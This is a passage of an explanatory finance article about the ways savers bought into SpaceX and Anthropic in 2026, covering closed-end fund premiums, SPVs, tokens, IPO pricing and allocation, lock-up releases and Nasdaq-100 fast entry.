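| 19 November 2026, just before Anthropic began trading | $24.26 | $38.32 (September 2026) | 37% discount |
| 24 November 2026, three trading days later | $24.25 | $38.32 (September 2026) | 37% discount |

The fund calculates its NAV only once a quarter, so the size of the premium in May depends on which NAV is used. CEF Connect lists the December NAV beside a premium of 92%, which fits a more recent NAV of about $27. The NAV then rose about 40%, to the $38.32 that Stock Analysis' *Destiny Tech100 Inc. (DXYZ)* gives for September, but an investor who bought at $52.50 in May had lost 54% by 24 November.

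Part of the rise in Destiny's NAV probably came from the savers who paid these premiums. Suppose a fund with a million shares and a NAV of $10 a share sells another million shares at $20. It now has $30 million across 2 million shares, so the NAV is $15. The old shareholders have gained $5 a share and the new ones have lost $5, though the fund's holdings haven't changed in value. In September 2025 Destiny Tech100 reported a portfolio of $153.3 million and a NAV of $11.37, which implies about 13.5 million shares. Stock Analysis now lists 47.7 million. US law generally bars such a fund from selling new shares below NAV, and for most of that time buyers were paying far above it.

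This fits the critics' account, in which late buyers enrich early holders, better than Anthropic's IPO did. The fund's chief executive sold $14.0 million of its shares and bought $1.8 million between July 2025 and November 2026, according to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading* (2026). But most of what new buyers overpaid went to other savers who had bought the fund earlier, not to the founders or backers of AI companies.

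It is less clear why the fund then fell to a discount. Savers could buy SpaceX directly from June and Anthropic from November, so they no longer needed the fund as a substitute. They may also have doubted the stated NAV. *Mit dieser unbekannten Aktie jetzt bei Anthropic, OpenAI und Co* (Regnat, 2026) warned of considerable risks in the fund, which holds some companies only indirectly. If a manager further up the chain charges fees or fails to deliver shares, the fund will receive less than the headline price suggests.

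On the day Anthropic listed, an investor on X gave the fund's holdings as 21% Anthropic, 13% OpenAI, 8% SpaceX, 18% other start-ups and 40% cash. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026) noted that so much cash made the discount on everything else steeper than the overall discount. If the investor's figures are right, each $24.26 share held about $15 in cash, so buyers were paying about $9 for other holdings that the fund had valued at $23. Saba Capital, a hedge fund known for buying closed-end funds at a discount and pressing them to close the gap, bought $5.1 million of Destiny shares on 24 November.

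Other listed funds carry the same risk. A Stock Analysis headline said the Fundrise Innovation Fund had jumped 1,200% on excitement about Anthropic and SpaceX, probably far more than its holdings had gained. The fund dropped 8.6% shortly before Anthropic began trading, while Destiny fell 4.8%, according to EconoTimes' *Fundrise Innovation Fund Falls 8.6% Before Anthropic Trading* (2026). Robinhood's fund, also a listed closed-end fund, got its OpenAI shares directly from OpenAI, so its investors avoided a chain of SPVs, but they can still pay too much for the fund's own shares.

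### Funds that trade close to their holdings' value

The ARK Venture Fund, which has held SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, avoids premiums by selling and buying back its shares at NAV. But it limits how much it buys back each quarter, typically to 5% of its shares. If investors ask to redeem 20%, each gets a quarter of what they requested, so a saver who wants $10,000 back would receive $2,500 and have to try again three months later. Such requests are likely to pile up in a crash.

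ARK's management fee has been 2.75% a year, which would take about 24% of the final value of an investment over ten years. That is far more than an index fund charges but less than many SPVs do. Savers also rely on the fund to value its private shares correctly. If it still values Larch at $200 when better informed investors would pay only $150, savers who cash out get too much and those who stay bear the loss.

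An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is easier to sell. Large trading firms can swap its shares for the assets behind them on any trading day, which normally keeps the price close to NAV. To honour those swaps, the fund must hold mainly assets it can sell quickly, and SEC rules cap harder-to-sell assets at 15%. If private shares make up 10% of an ETF and double in value, they add only 10% to the fund's value.

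New investment can further reduce the proportion of an ETF held in private shares. An ETF with $100 million, including $10 million of SpaceX, might advertise that holding and attract another $400 million. If it can't obtain more SpaceX shares, their proportion of the fund falls from 10% to 2%. When investors withdraw, the manager sells listed shares to pay them, which leaves the remaining investors with a growing proportion of assets that are hard to sell. At least one of these ETFs, the ERShares Private-Public Crossover ETF, held SpaceX through an SPV, so its investors also depended on the terms of that SPV.

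### Tokens and perpetual futures

A token is an entry on a blockchain, a shared digital record, that people can trade at any hour. The company that issues a token tied to Anthropic may say that it holds a stake in an SPV that owns Anthropic shares. The buyer has a claim on the issuer, but sometimes has no claim to the SPV stake or the shares. If the issuer fails, or Anthropic treats the SPV's purchase of the shares as void, the token may be worth nothing.

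Kang's *Anthropic Says Unauthorized Tokenized Private-Share Trades Are Void*, citing CoinDesk, reports that prices on the platform PreStocks implied Anthropic was worth more than $1.5 trillion in May 2026, although the platform held only about $23 million in assets. Professional investors were then negotiating to buy shares from Anthropic at a $900 billion valuation. Token buyers were paying about as much as IPO buyers would six months later, but the IPO buyers got actual shares. Some of these tokens lost almost 40% of their value after Anthropic and OpenAI issued warnings that month, according to Allocations' *How to Buy Anthropic Pre-IPO Stock (2026 Guide)* (2026). Allocations sells services to SPVs, which compete with tokens for the same buyers.

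Robinhood had tried something similar in Europe the summer before, when it gave customers tokens linked to OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI said the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved them. Lithuania's central bank, which supervises Robinhood's European business, asked the firm to explain how the tokens worked. In the United States, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce pointed out that putting a security on a blockchain does not exempt it from securities law.

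Perpetual futures are contracts between traders that pay out according to changes in a price and have no end date. No shares back them, even nominally. To keep the contract close to the price it is meant to follow, one side makes regular payments to the other. When the contract trades too high, traders betting on a rise pay those betting on a fall. This works fairly well for bitcoin, which trades constantly. A private company has no such market price, so the platform must use an estimate or the contract's own recent prices.

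Traders usually put down only part of the sum they bet, so a saver with $1,000 might bet $5,000 on Larch. A fall of 20% would wipe out the $1,000. The platform would normally close the bet before then, so the saver would not recover the loss even if the price rose again the next day. If payments come to 0.01% of the bet every eight hours, the saver also owes about $550 over a year, more than half of the money put down. Perpetual futures may suit a trader who expects a price to move within days, but they are a poor way to share in a company's growth over several years.

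### Whether these routes support the case for wider access

Supporters of wider access can point out that savers who were kept out of funding rounds still bought into private companies, but through more expensive and riskier substitutes. A person who could have invested $10,000 at Anthropic's February 2026 price would have had about $32,000 at the IPO price, or about $26,300 through an SPV that took 5% upfront and 20% of the profit. Many of the losses described above came from the price of access, and people would have avoided them by buying from the company at the price professionals paid.

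The accredited investor test is not the main cause of those costs, however. Most SPV investors already pass it. Garfinkle describes them as doctors, lawyers, dentists and entrepreneurs, and they still paid several layers of fees because the companies would not sell to them directly. One market insider guessed, very roughly, that investors were trying to put as much as $1 trillion into $30 billion to $50 billion of Anthropic shares in the spring. Loosening the test would have let more people compete for the same SPVs without creating more shares, and managers could probably have charged even more.

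The doctors' experience also weakens the case for the test as it stands, since many people who passed it evidently did not know whose shares they were buying. An exam might help investors with simple fees, but financial knowledge can't reveal a markup that the seller conceals. Requiring every SPV to prove its ownership of the shares and disclose its total fees across all layers would protect both rich and poor buyers, whether or not Congress lets more people invest.

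Destiny's record is harder for supporters of wider access to explain. Savers could buy into a regulated fund with stakes in successful companies without passing a wealth test, but those who bought in May 2026 lost half their money while the companies did well. Wider access is easier to defend when it comes through funds that buy shares from companies with their approval and sell to savers at net asset value.

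## What buyers of SpaceX and Anthropic shares received in 2026

Savers who waited for the listings avoided SPV fees and got real shares, but the price they paid depended on how they bought. Anthropic's banks fixed the IPO price at $83 on the evening of 18 November. When trading opened at 11:50 the next morning, the first buyers paid $111.50. For $1,000, a saver who was allocated shares at the IPO price got 12, while one who bought at the first trade got just under nine.

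### How banks set the price

Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, wants to sell 1.5 million shares. Its banks announce a range of $270 to $300, and its executives spend a week or two meeting fund managers. Each fund then tells the banks how many shares it would buy and at what price. The banks add up the orders, a process called bookbuilding:

| Price per share | Shares investors would buy at that price |
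|---|---|
| $270 | 9 million |
| $300 | 6 million |
| $330 | 3 million |
| $360 | 1.5 million |

Larch could sell every share at $360. The banks will probably choose a lower price, such as $300, and divide 1.5 million shares among investors who asked for 6 million. They can choose how much of each order to fill. A pension fund that usually keeps its shares for years might get half of what it ordered, and a hedge fund that usually sells within days might get almost nothing. The banks also set aside some shares for brokerages, which divide them among their customers by their own rules.

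Anthropic's price followed this pattern. Its banks set the price at $83, above their first range but far below what the first buyers on the exchange paid the next morning.

Banks have less reason than a company going public to push for the highest price. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody's bragging about* that Anthropic paid its banks 0.676% of the money raised in the main offering, about $550 million, and SpaceX paid 0.666%, about $500 million. The finance professor Jay Ritter told Tully that these were the lowest percentages he had ever seen.

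At such rates, charging $1 more for each of Anthropic's 980 million shares would have earned the banks about $6.6 million in extra fees. Charging $1 less would have saved their clients $980 million. If those clients had returned just 1% of that in extra trading commissions, the banks would have collected $9.8 million, more than the fees they lost. But a bank that underprices one company's shares too obviously may find it harder to win the next company's business.

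Banks also usually sell about 15% more shares than the main offering contains. If the price rises, they cover the excess by using an option to buy the extra shares from the company at the IPO price. If it falls, they buy shares on the exchange instead, which supports the price. Anthropic announced that its banks had used their whole option by the day after the listing, so they probably had few oversold shares left to buy back when the price dropped below $83 the following week.

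### Why the first trade is often higher

Investors who received only part of their order, or could not get an allocation at all, may try to buy shares when trading starts. Many of those who did receive shares plan to keep them. Nasdaq matches the waiting orders in an opening auction, and buyers who have not set a maximum price pay the auction price.

Banks set the price too low partly because they need honest answers from fund managers. A manager who would pay $360 for a Larch share has no reason to admit it if the banks will then charge $360. So the banks raise the price only part of the way and give generous allocations to funds that revealed strong demand, which rewards them for the information. Ritter's less flattering explanation, that banks use cheap shares to please favoured clients, could also be true.

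Economists call the first-day gain on all the shares sold "money left on the table". The figures below include the shares sold under the banks' options.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| IPO price | $135 | $83 |
| First-day close | $160.95 | $97.17 |
| First-day rise | 19.2% | 17.1% |
| Shares sold in the IPO | 638.9 million | 1,127 million |
| Money left on the table | $16.6 billion | $16.0 billion |

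Anthropic's business partners also paid $83 a share for the 313 million shares they bought alongside the IPO, which were worth $4.4 billion more at the first-day close. That brings the total Anthropic gave up by selling below the closing price to about $20 billion, which Ritter told Tully was the most for any company ever.

Judged by that day's close, the IPO moved wealth from early holders to new buyers, the reverse of what critics of these listings fear. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares, and that these were the only existing shares in the offering. At the first-day close, each founder's shares were worth about $48 million more than the founder had received for them.

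Novaknown draws the opposite conclusion, that the founders locked in a price hype had already raised, while most of the public had to pay more. Both descriptions are accurate. The founders gave up a possible gain for certainty, and four trading days later the shares closed at $81.91, slightly less than the founders had received.

That fall is also a reason to doubt the $20 billion figure, which is right only if Anthropic could have sold 1.44 billion shares at a price set by one day's trading. Tully suggests a Dutch auction, in which investors bid for shares and everyone pays the highest price at which all the shares sell. Anthropic might have raised more that way, but an auction does not guarantee an accurate price. Google used a form of auction for its 2004 IPO, and its shares still rose 18% on the first day.

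### Why small buyers get more of the weak offerings

A saver who orders shares in every IPO may not profit, even if IPO shares usually jump in price. *Why New Issues Are Underpriced* (1986), by the economist Kevin Rock, attributes this to adverse selection, in which savers get a small part of the good offerings and as much as they want of the bad ones. They would face the same problem in private funding rounds.

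Suppose Larch and a weaker rival both list at $300. Professional investors can tell them apart, but savers cannot, so savers order both.

| | Larch | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Value once trading starts | $360 | $270 |
| Shares for sale | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Orders from professionals | 4.5 million | None |
| Orders from savers | 1.5 million | 1.5 million |
| Shares received by a saver who ordered 20 | 5 | 20 |
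| Saver's gain or loss | $300 gain | $600 loss |

The two offerings rise by 5% on average, yet the saver loses $300. Rock used this problem, known as the winner's curse, to explain why IPO prices are low. If savers lose money on average, they will eventually stop ordering, and companies like the rival will be unable to sell their shares. In this example, both companies would have to charge $288 for savers to break even. The average first-day gain would then be about 9%, and all of it would go to the professionals who ordered only Larch.

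Rock's model implies that published average first-day returns can overstate what investors earn. A 17% rise on the first day is the return on a full allocation, and few people get a full allocation in an offering that rises that much. The model assumes that professionals know more than savers, which may be less true of a company as closely studied as Anthropic than of a small, obscure one.

In Rock's model, heavy demand is a good sign only if it comes from well-informed investors. Individuals ordered far more shares in the South Korean AI company than they could get, before its price fell by almost a third.

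### How much went to savers

SpaceX set aside about 20% of its IPO for retail investors, down from a planned 30%, Dina reported. Anthropic set aside about 15%, the bottom of the range it had reportedly considered, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). If these percentages refer to the main offerings, retail investors received about $15 billion of SpaceX shares and $12 billion of Anthropic shares at the IPO prices.

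Institutions received at least four fifths of each offering, although the retail allocations were large and some IPOs offer savers almost nothing. On the first day, the Anthropic shares allocated to retail investors gained about $2 billion in value, while those allocated to institutions gained about $12 billion.

Rock would predict the cut from 30% to 20% at SpaceX, a popular offering, because banks need savers less when institutions want more shares than they can get. But the banks may have had other reasons, such as receiving fewer orders from savers than they had hoped. Because both offerings were popular, they also can't test the other half of Rock's argument, that savers receive more of the shares in weak offerings.

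A saver's chance of being allocated shares depended partly on where they had an account. Anthropic said only, in its registration statement, that the banks might set aside shares for their online brokerage customers. JPMorgan was to run the US retail offering, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina, and some Europeans could also take part. Everyone else had to wait for trading to start before they could buy shares.

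### Anthropic's shares since the listing

On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, reached $115.10 and closed at $97.17. They closed at $88.30 the next day, a Friday. On Tuesday 24 November they fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91 (Faridi 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*).

Technology shares as a whole were also falling. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 had entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak, and that Nvidia had just had its worst week since 2008. But the wider market does not fully explain the fall in Anthropic's shares. On Monday 23 November, Nvidia rose nearly 30% after it reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and other AI shares rose with it, but Anthropic's did not.

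Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on 4 December, recovering to $91.88 by the close, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The table uses that price to show what $1,000 became for people who bought at different times, before brokerage charges or tax.

| When the person bought | Price paid | Value on 24 November | Value on 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
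| In the IPO | $83.00 | $987 | $1,107 |
| First trade | $111.50 | $735 | $824 |
| First-day high | $115.10 | $712 | $798 |
| First-day close | $97.17 | $843 | $946 |
| Second-day close | $88.30 | $928 | $1,041 |

News reports differ on the closing price on 4 December. EconoTimes gives it as $91.88, while two Chinese news reports together imply about $126. The EconoTimes figure is probably safer because it is stated directly, but the higher price is possible, since the shares had reportedly set a closing record of $106.45 after their November low. Someone who bought at the first trade would have lost 18% at $91.88 but gained 13% at $126.

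A person who paid $111.50 a share got 26% fewer shares for the same money than a person who paid $83. If both keep their shares, the first person's holding will be worth 26% less, whatever the share price.

People who received an allocation and quickly sold it also profited from the early jump. An investor who got $1,000 of shares in the IPO could sell them at the first trade for $1,343. The buyer's shares were worth $987 by the close on 24 November.

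Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, MarketWatch reported, equal to about three quarters of the shares sold in the IPO. The same share can change hands many times in a day, so this figure does not show what fraction of IPO buyers sold. It also does not show how many of the buyers were savers.

### SpaceX's shares since June

SpaceX has traded for almost six months, long enough for its price to cross the IPO price several times.

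| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, 11 June | $135 | |
| First close, 12 June | $160.95 | 19% above |
| Peak in the first days of trading | Over $225 | At least 67% above |
| Early August | About $117 | 13% below |
| 23 September | $148.36 | 10% above |
| 23 October | $147.49 | 9% above |
| 27 November | $127.44 | 6% below |
| 4 December | About $132 | 2% below |

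The June and early August prices come from Tully and from Brown's *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO* (2026). The autumn prices come from two EconoTimes articles, *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026) and *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). The last price is calculated from the $134 price and 1.51% gain reported for early on 7 December in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

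On 4 December, $1,000 invested in the SpaceX IPO was worth about $978. The same amount was worth $820 if invested at the first day's close, at most $587 if invested at $225 a share, and about $1,128 if invested in early August at $117 a share. Buying in the IPO was much better than buying in the first few days but worse than waiting two months, though nobody could have known that in June.

The retail portion of the IPO shows only who received shares at $135. Brown infers from it that many of the people buying above $225 were ordinary savers, but some of the savers who received shares may have been selling at $225, for a profit of two thirds in a few days. Institutions may have been among the buyers.

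SpaceX's share price swings too much for any single date to be a good measure of how buyers did. The shares rose 7.79% on 21 October and fell 9.14% the next day, so every buyer's shares were worth about 10% more on 21 October than on 22 October.

### When early holders can sell

Lock-ups traditionally lasted 180 days and ended all at once. SpaceX and Anthropic instead chose to release shares in stages, which spreads out any sales.

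Brown reported that investors could trade fewer than 5% of SpaceX's shares before the first large release. Analysts expected a release on 6 August to make about another 20% of the company's shares tradable, more than quadrupling the number available. Morningstar analyst Nicolas Owens thought "most of the available shares will come to market", because the holders had paid little for them and had waited a long time. The last release for most holders is on 9 December.

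Any collapse in the price was brief. It rose 27% in seven weeks, from about $117 just before the August release to $148.36 on 23 September. The extra shares may still have had an effect. Owens also suggested that traders had pushed the price down beforehand because they expected the release. The shares may then have recovered because early holders sold less than traders had feared, or because of good news about SpaceX or the market. They fell again in November, shortly before the December release, but so did technology shares in general.

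Anthropic's lock-up is more unusual because some early holders could sell from the first day of trading. The following table uses MarketWatch's figures from the final prospectus. Its last column counts the 1.127 billion shares sold in the IPO plus all shares released so far.

| Earliest date | Shares released, at most | Total that could trade |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | 1.44 billion |
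| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1.75 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2.05 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2.40 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2.75 billion |
| Second full trading day after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | 4.45 billion |

The December release comes 27 days after the date of the prospectus, and the January and February releases come after 48, 62 and 76 days. Further releases follow each set of results until all the shares can be sold. The total of 4.45 billion is about a third of the 13.4 billion shares Anthropic had issued by the end of the IPO. Lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, more than had been issued, because they include shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive later.

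The shares released on 19 November belonged to directors and officers other than the founders, and to current and former employees and consultants. Together they could sell no more than 10% of their locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The article gives a slightly higher maximum of 316 million shares, from an earlier draft, which implies that the group had about 3.2 billion shares or rights to shares.

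This release is stronger evidence than the IPO that late buyers pay for early holders' exit. The founders sold about 24 million shares in the offering at $83, but staff and directors could sell up to 315 million on the first day at market prices. If they had sold them all at that day's close, they would have received about $31 billion, a third of what the IPO raised. Their buyers would have lost about 16% by 24 November.

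The number of shares they sold is unknown, and some may have sold only to spread their risk. Ritter told Tully that the early release was unique and that the extra supply might make the first days of trading less volatile. The extra supply may also have spared savers from paying even more. If only IPO shares had been for sale, the first buyers might have bid the price up further, as optimists do when there are few sellers.

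In the MarketWatch article, the fund manager Michael Kramer warns that such a large supply could push the price down over the next year, though he accepts that the holders may never sell. Index funds will also add some demand, because they have to buy more shares as the lock-up ends. The lock-up schedule has been public since before the IPO, so today's price should already reflect it, at least in part.

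### What happened when earlier lock-ups ended

Laura Field and Gordon Hanka's *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) tested how well prices allow for these dates, using 1,948 lock-ups from US IPOs between 1988 and 1997. On average, shares did about 1.5% worse than normally expected over the three days around the end of a lock-up. Trading volume rose by about 40% and stayed higher. Both effects were much larger at companies with venture capital backing, where venture capitalists sold more aggressively than executives did.

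The average fall in price when a lock-up ends counts against the claim that prices after a listing are fully fair, because everyone knows the date in advance. A trader who knew the pattern could have sold beforehand and bought back later. But the cost of borrowing and trading shares could use up most of a 1.5% profit, so the pattern might last even among careful traders. The fall, which comes to $15 on $1,000 of shares, is also too small to support the stronger claim that the end of a lock-up regularly ruins savers.

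Their results may not fully apply to SpaceX and Anthropic. Most of the lock-ups they studied released the shares all at once, whereas a staged release gives traders several smaller releases to prepare for. The two companies are also far larger than any that listed in the 1990s, and a single release can be worth tens of billions of dollars, which might make it harder to find enough buyers. But far more analysts and traders follow these companies, so traders are less likely to be unprepared.

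A repeat of the average effect would be almost impossible to see in SpaceX's price alone. A 1.5% fall on a $132 share is about $2, and in October the shares moved several times that much on consecutive days.

### How little a few months of prices can settle

Buyers in SpaceX's IPO had roughly broken even after almost six months. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO had a modest gain after two weeks, or a large one if the higher reported price is correct. Neither result shows whether the IPO price was fair.

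Other shares were also falling, so the IPO buyers who were down 1.3% on 24 November may have lost less that week than they would have in an index fund. However, the fund would have spread their risk much more widely.

The losses of people who bought in the first hours of trading are somewhat more informative, because both companies' shares soon traded for much less. These losses fit the idea that the keenest buyers set the price when few shares are for sale. However, the two companies are in the same industry and listed five months apart, so they provide little more than two examples of this.

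Researchers need a lot of data to tell whether newly listed shares return less than similar shares. Suppose they return 5 percentage points less each year, and a single company's result typically differs from that average by 60 points in either direction. By a rough calculation, a researcher would need about 576 years of one company's prices to distinguish the shortfall from chance with reasonable confidence, or one year of prices from 576 companies whose results were independent of each other. In practice, new technology shares tend to rise and fall together, so researchers need many companies that listed in many different years.

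## How index funds and retirement accounts came to hold the new shares

Many savers own SpaceX shares without having chosen to buy them. On 7 July 2026, less than four weeks after its listing, SpaceX joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track the index had to buy its shares. According to The Pulse of NH's *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx* (2026), SpaceX would almost certainly end up in many people's 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that US employers offer their staff. Anthropic is due to join the index on 21 December.

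### Why an index fund has to buy

The manager of an index fund tries to match the return of the index, minus a small fee, and investors judge the manager largely by how close the fund comes. Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, joins an index with a weight of 1%, and a fund with $10 billion tracks that index. The manager has to buy $100 million of Larch shares and pays for them by selling about 1% of everything else the fund holds. If the manager waits a week for a better price and Larch rises 10%, the fund falls $10 million behind its index.

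The safest way for a fund to match its index is to buy Larch at the closing price on the last day before Larch enters the index, because the index counts Larch's gains and losses from that price. If that price is 20% too high, savers bear the loss when it later falls, but comparing the fund with its index does not reveal the loss because it lowers both equally.

This habit concentrates trading in a few minutes. Randewich's *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next* reports that investors traded about $19 billion of SpaceX shares on 26 June, the last day before the company entered the Russell indexes, with almost half of that in the final minutes. The price rose only 0.15% that day, so the funds found plenty of sellers.

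A company's weight in an index fund determines how much a saver can lose on it. Someone with $100,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund that has 2% in one company loses $1,000 if that company's share price halves.

### Entry rules in 2026

Index providers treated the same new listings very differently.

| Index | Shortest wait for a very large listing | Profit test | Weight given to a company with a small float |
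|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | 15 trading days | None | Up to three times the value of its float |
| S&P 500 | 12 months | A profit over the last four quarters combined and in the latest quarter | Value of its float, which must be at least 10% of its shares |
| Russell 1000 and 3000 | SpaceX entered after ten trading days | None | Value of its float |
| Total-market indexes | About a week in the fastest case | None | Value of its float |

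S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, refused to relax its rules for SpaceX, Asianet Newsable reported, while FTSE Russell and MSCI admitted the company quickly. SpaceX would have failed the S&P 500's profit test anyway, because it lost $4.9 billion in 2025, according to Financial News (2026). Free Press Journal reported that the company cannot join the index until at least 12 months after its listing. The same wait would keep Anthropic out until at least November 2027.

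Total-market indexes are meant to include nearly every listed US company, so their providers have little reason to delay adding a new one. The CRSP index that Vanguard's largest fund has long followed can add a big listing after five trading days.

Senator Warren's complaint that index funds would force millions of savers to own SpaceX is true of some funds but not others. A saver whose whole account is in an S&P 500 fund has only small indirect stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, through Alphabet, which owns part of both, and Amazon, which owns part of Anthropic. But many 401(k) plans put employees who don't choose a fund into a target-date fund, which mixes shares and bonds according to the year they expect to retire. Some of these funds hold the whole US market, so their savers own the new shares.

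Savers in index funds hold modest amounts of the new shares. Suppose all listed US shares are worth $75 trillion, and the float includes about a quarter of SpaceX's shares at $132 each and 1.44 billion Anthropic shares at $121 each. A saver with $100,000 in a total-market fund would then hold about $580 of SpaceX and $230 of Anthropic, and would lose about $405 if both prices halved.

### What Nasdaq changed before SpaceX listed

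In early 2026, while preparing its IPO, SpaceX reportedly asked index providers for faster entry to their indexes. Nasdaq consulted on new rules for its main index from 2 to 27 February. According to Nasdaq (2026), the new rules took effect on 1 May, six weeks before SpaceX's listing.

A newly listed company previously had to wait at least three months to join the Nasdaq 100, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026) reported. Even then, it could normally join only at the annual review in December or when another company left. At least 10% of its shares also had to be available for trading. Under the new fast entry rule, a company whose total value ranks among the index's 40 largest can join after 15 trading days, and no other company has to leave. In its consultation document, Nasdaq (2026) put the value needed to rank in the top 40 at about $100 billion.

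Nasdaq also dropped the 10% minimum float. Without that change, fast entry would not have helped SpaceX, since only about 5% of its shares could trade at first. Nasdaq instead capped a company's weight at a multiple of its float, first proposing five times the float and then settling on three. The table shows the value the index would use to weight a company worth $1 trillion, all of it in listed shares.

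| Float | Old rule | February proposal | Rule since May 2026 | An index that counts only float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Excluded | $300 billion | $180 billion | $60 billion |
| 12% | $1 trillion | $600 billion | $360 billion | $120 billion |
| 40% | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $400 billion |

Under the new rule, a company with a 6% float can now enter the index, and one with a 12% float no longer counts in full. Both still get three times the weight they would have in an index based on float alone.

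Nasdaq's main reason was that an index of its largest companies should include those companies. Companies now stay private for longer, so they are bigger and better known by the time they list. Nasdaq (2026) argues that investors trade such companies so heavily that a fair price should emerge sooner than it would for a small, little-known one. But SpaceX's share price almost halved between the first days of trading and early August, so investors were still far from agreeing on a price when the funds bought.

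Most of the fund managers who answered the consultation supported fast entry. Some would have preferred a wait longer than the 15 days Nasdaq ultimately kept, and others wanted only five to ten days. In its summary of the responses, Nasdaq (2026) reported that several individual investors objected in nearly identical words. They feared that a shorter wait would leave less time for the price to settle, and that index funds would put savers' money into unproven or overvalued companies.

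Other respondents worried that funds might have to buy more shares than were available. Nasdaq replied with the example of a $1 trillion company that floats 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The index would count the company as worth $180 billion, which in March 2026 would have given it a weight of about 1%. Funds with $600 billion between them would then have to buy $6 billion of its shares, a tenth of the float. The example addresses the concern about a shortage, but not the objection that savers may pay too much.

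Nasdaq also has a commercial interest in the rules, because it earns money from listings and competes for them with the New York Stock Exchange. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) notes that some companies have moved their listings to Nasdaq for a place in the index. Ultumus, a firm that supplies index data, accused Nasdaq of treating the index as a marketing tool and the passive investor as "the patsy". Nasdaq's motives do not determine whether the rule is a good one, and FTSE Russell and MSCI, which do not run a rival US exchange, also admitted SpaceX early. But a provider could keep its old rules, as S&P did when it left the largest listing in history out of its main index.

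### SpaceX in July and Anthropic in December

News reports disagree about whether Anthropic is entering the Nasdaq-100 by fast entry or through the annual review, and both descriptions are partly right. Nasdaq ranks a new company on its seventh trading day, announces the result on the tenth, and normally adds the company before trading opens on the sixteenth.

| Step | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
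| First trading day | 12 June | 19 November |
| Ranking, on day 7 | 23 June | 30 November |
| Announcement, on day 10 | 26 June | 3 December |
| Normal fast entry date | 7 July | 11 December |
| Entry date | 7 July | 21 December |

Anthropic qualified under the fast entry rule, as 钛媒体's *Anthropic将于12月21日纳入纳斯达克100指数* reported, citing Nasdaq's announcement. Its normal entry date fell just before the annual review, so Nasdaq moved its entry to December 21, when the year's other changes take effect. Without the rule, Anthropic could not have joined at this review, because it had been listed for only a month, and it might have had to wait until December 2027.

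Analysts differ widely on how much Anthropic stock the funds will need to buy. JPMorgan expects purchases of $12.7 billion, according to 金融界's *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives a market estimate of $6 billion, of which $4.5 billion would come from Invesco QQQ. Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about $4.6 billion.

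In its June announcement about SpaceX, Nasdaq (2026) said that products with more than $800 billion tracked the index. On that basis, the estimates imply a weight for Anthropic of between 0.6% and 1.6%. Part of the difference between the estimates may come from the share price, which rose by almost half in the six trading days to 3 December. An estimate made before that rise would be about a third lower than one made after it. At MarketWatch's closing price of $121.04 for 3 December, JPMorgan's figure is equivalent to about 105 million shares, or 9% of those sold in the IPO. That price also makes the lower of the two closing prices reported for 4 December, $91.88, very hard to believe.

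Funds that track other indexes had already begun to buy. MSCI added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and FTSE Russell will add it at its December review.

### Whether the forced buying cost savers $500 million

The forced buying of SpaceX shares cost retirement savers $500 million, according to one press estimate. The figure most likely combines the size of the purchases with the fall in price that followed. Dave Nadig, an exchange-traded fund analyst, estimated before the listing that Nasdaq-100 funds would have to buy about $7 billion of SpaceX shares in one session. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the index, according to The Queenslander's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026). Funds that bought $7 billion of shares at the previous close would have lost about $490 million on paper by that evening.

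JPMorgan expected purchases of only $4.3 billion, which would reduce the loss to about $300 million. Retirement savers would bear only part of that, because traders, foreign investors and institutions also own Nasdaq-100 funds. Even the full $490 million loss would be about $61 for each $100,000 invested in products that track the index.

A one-day fall in the share price is also a poor measure of what forced buying cost the funds. SpaceX's shares might have dropped because of bad news or a weak market, and the funds still held them afterwards. The cost is the extra amount the funds paid because so many of them had to buy at once. If their orders raised the price by 1%, they overpaid by $43 million to $70 million. For them to overpay by $500 million, their orders would have had to raise the price by 7% to 12%.

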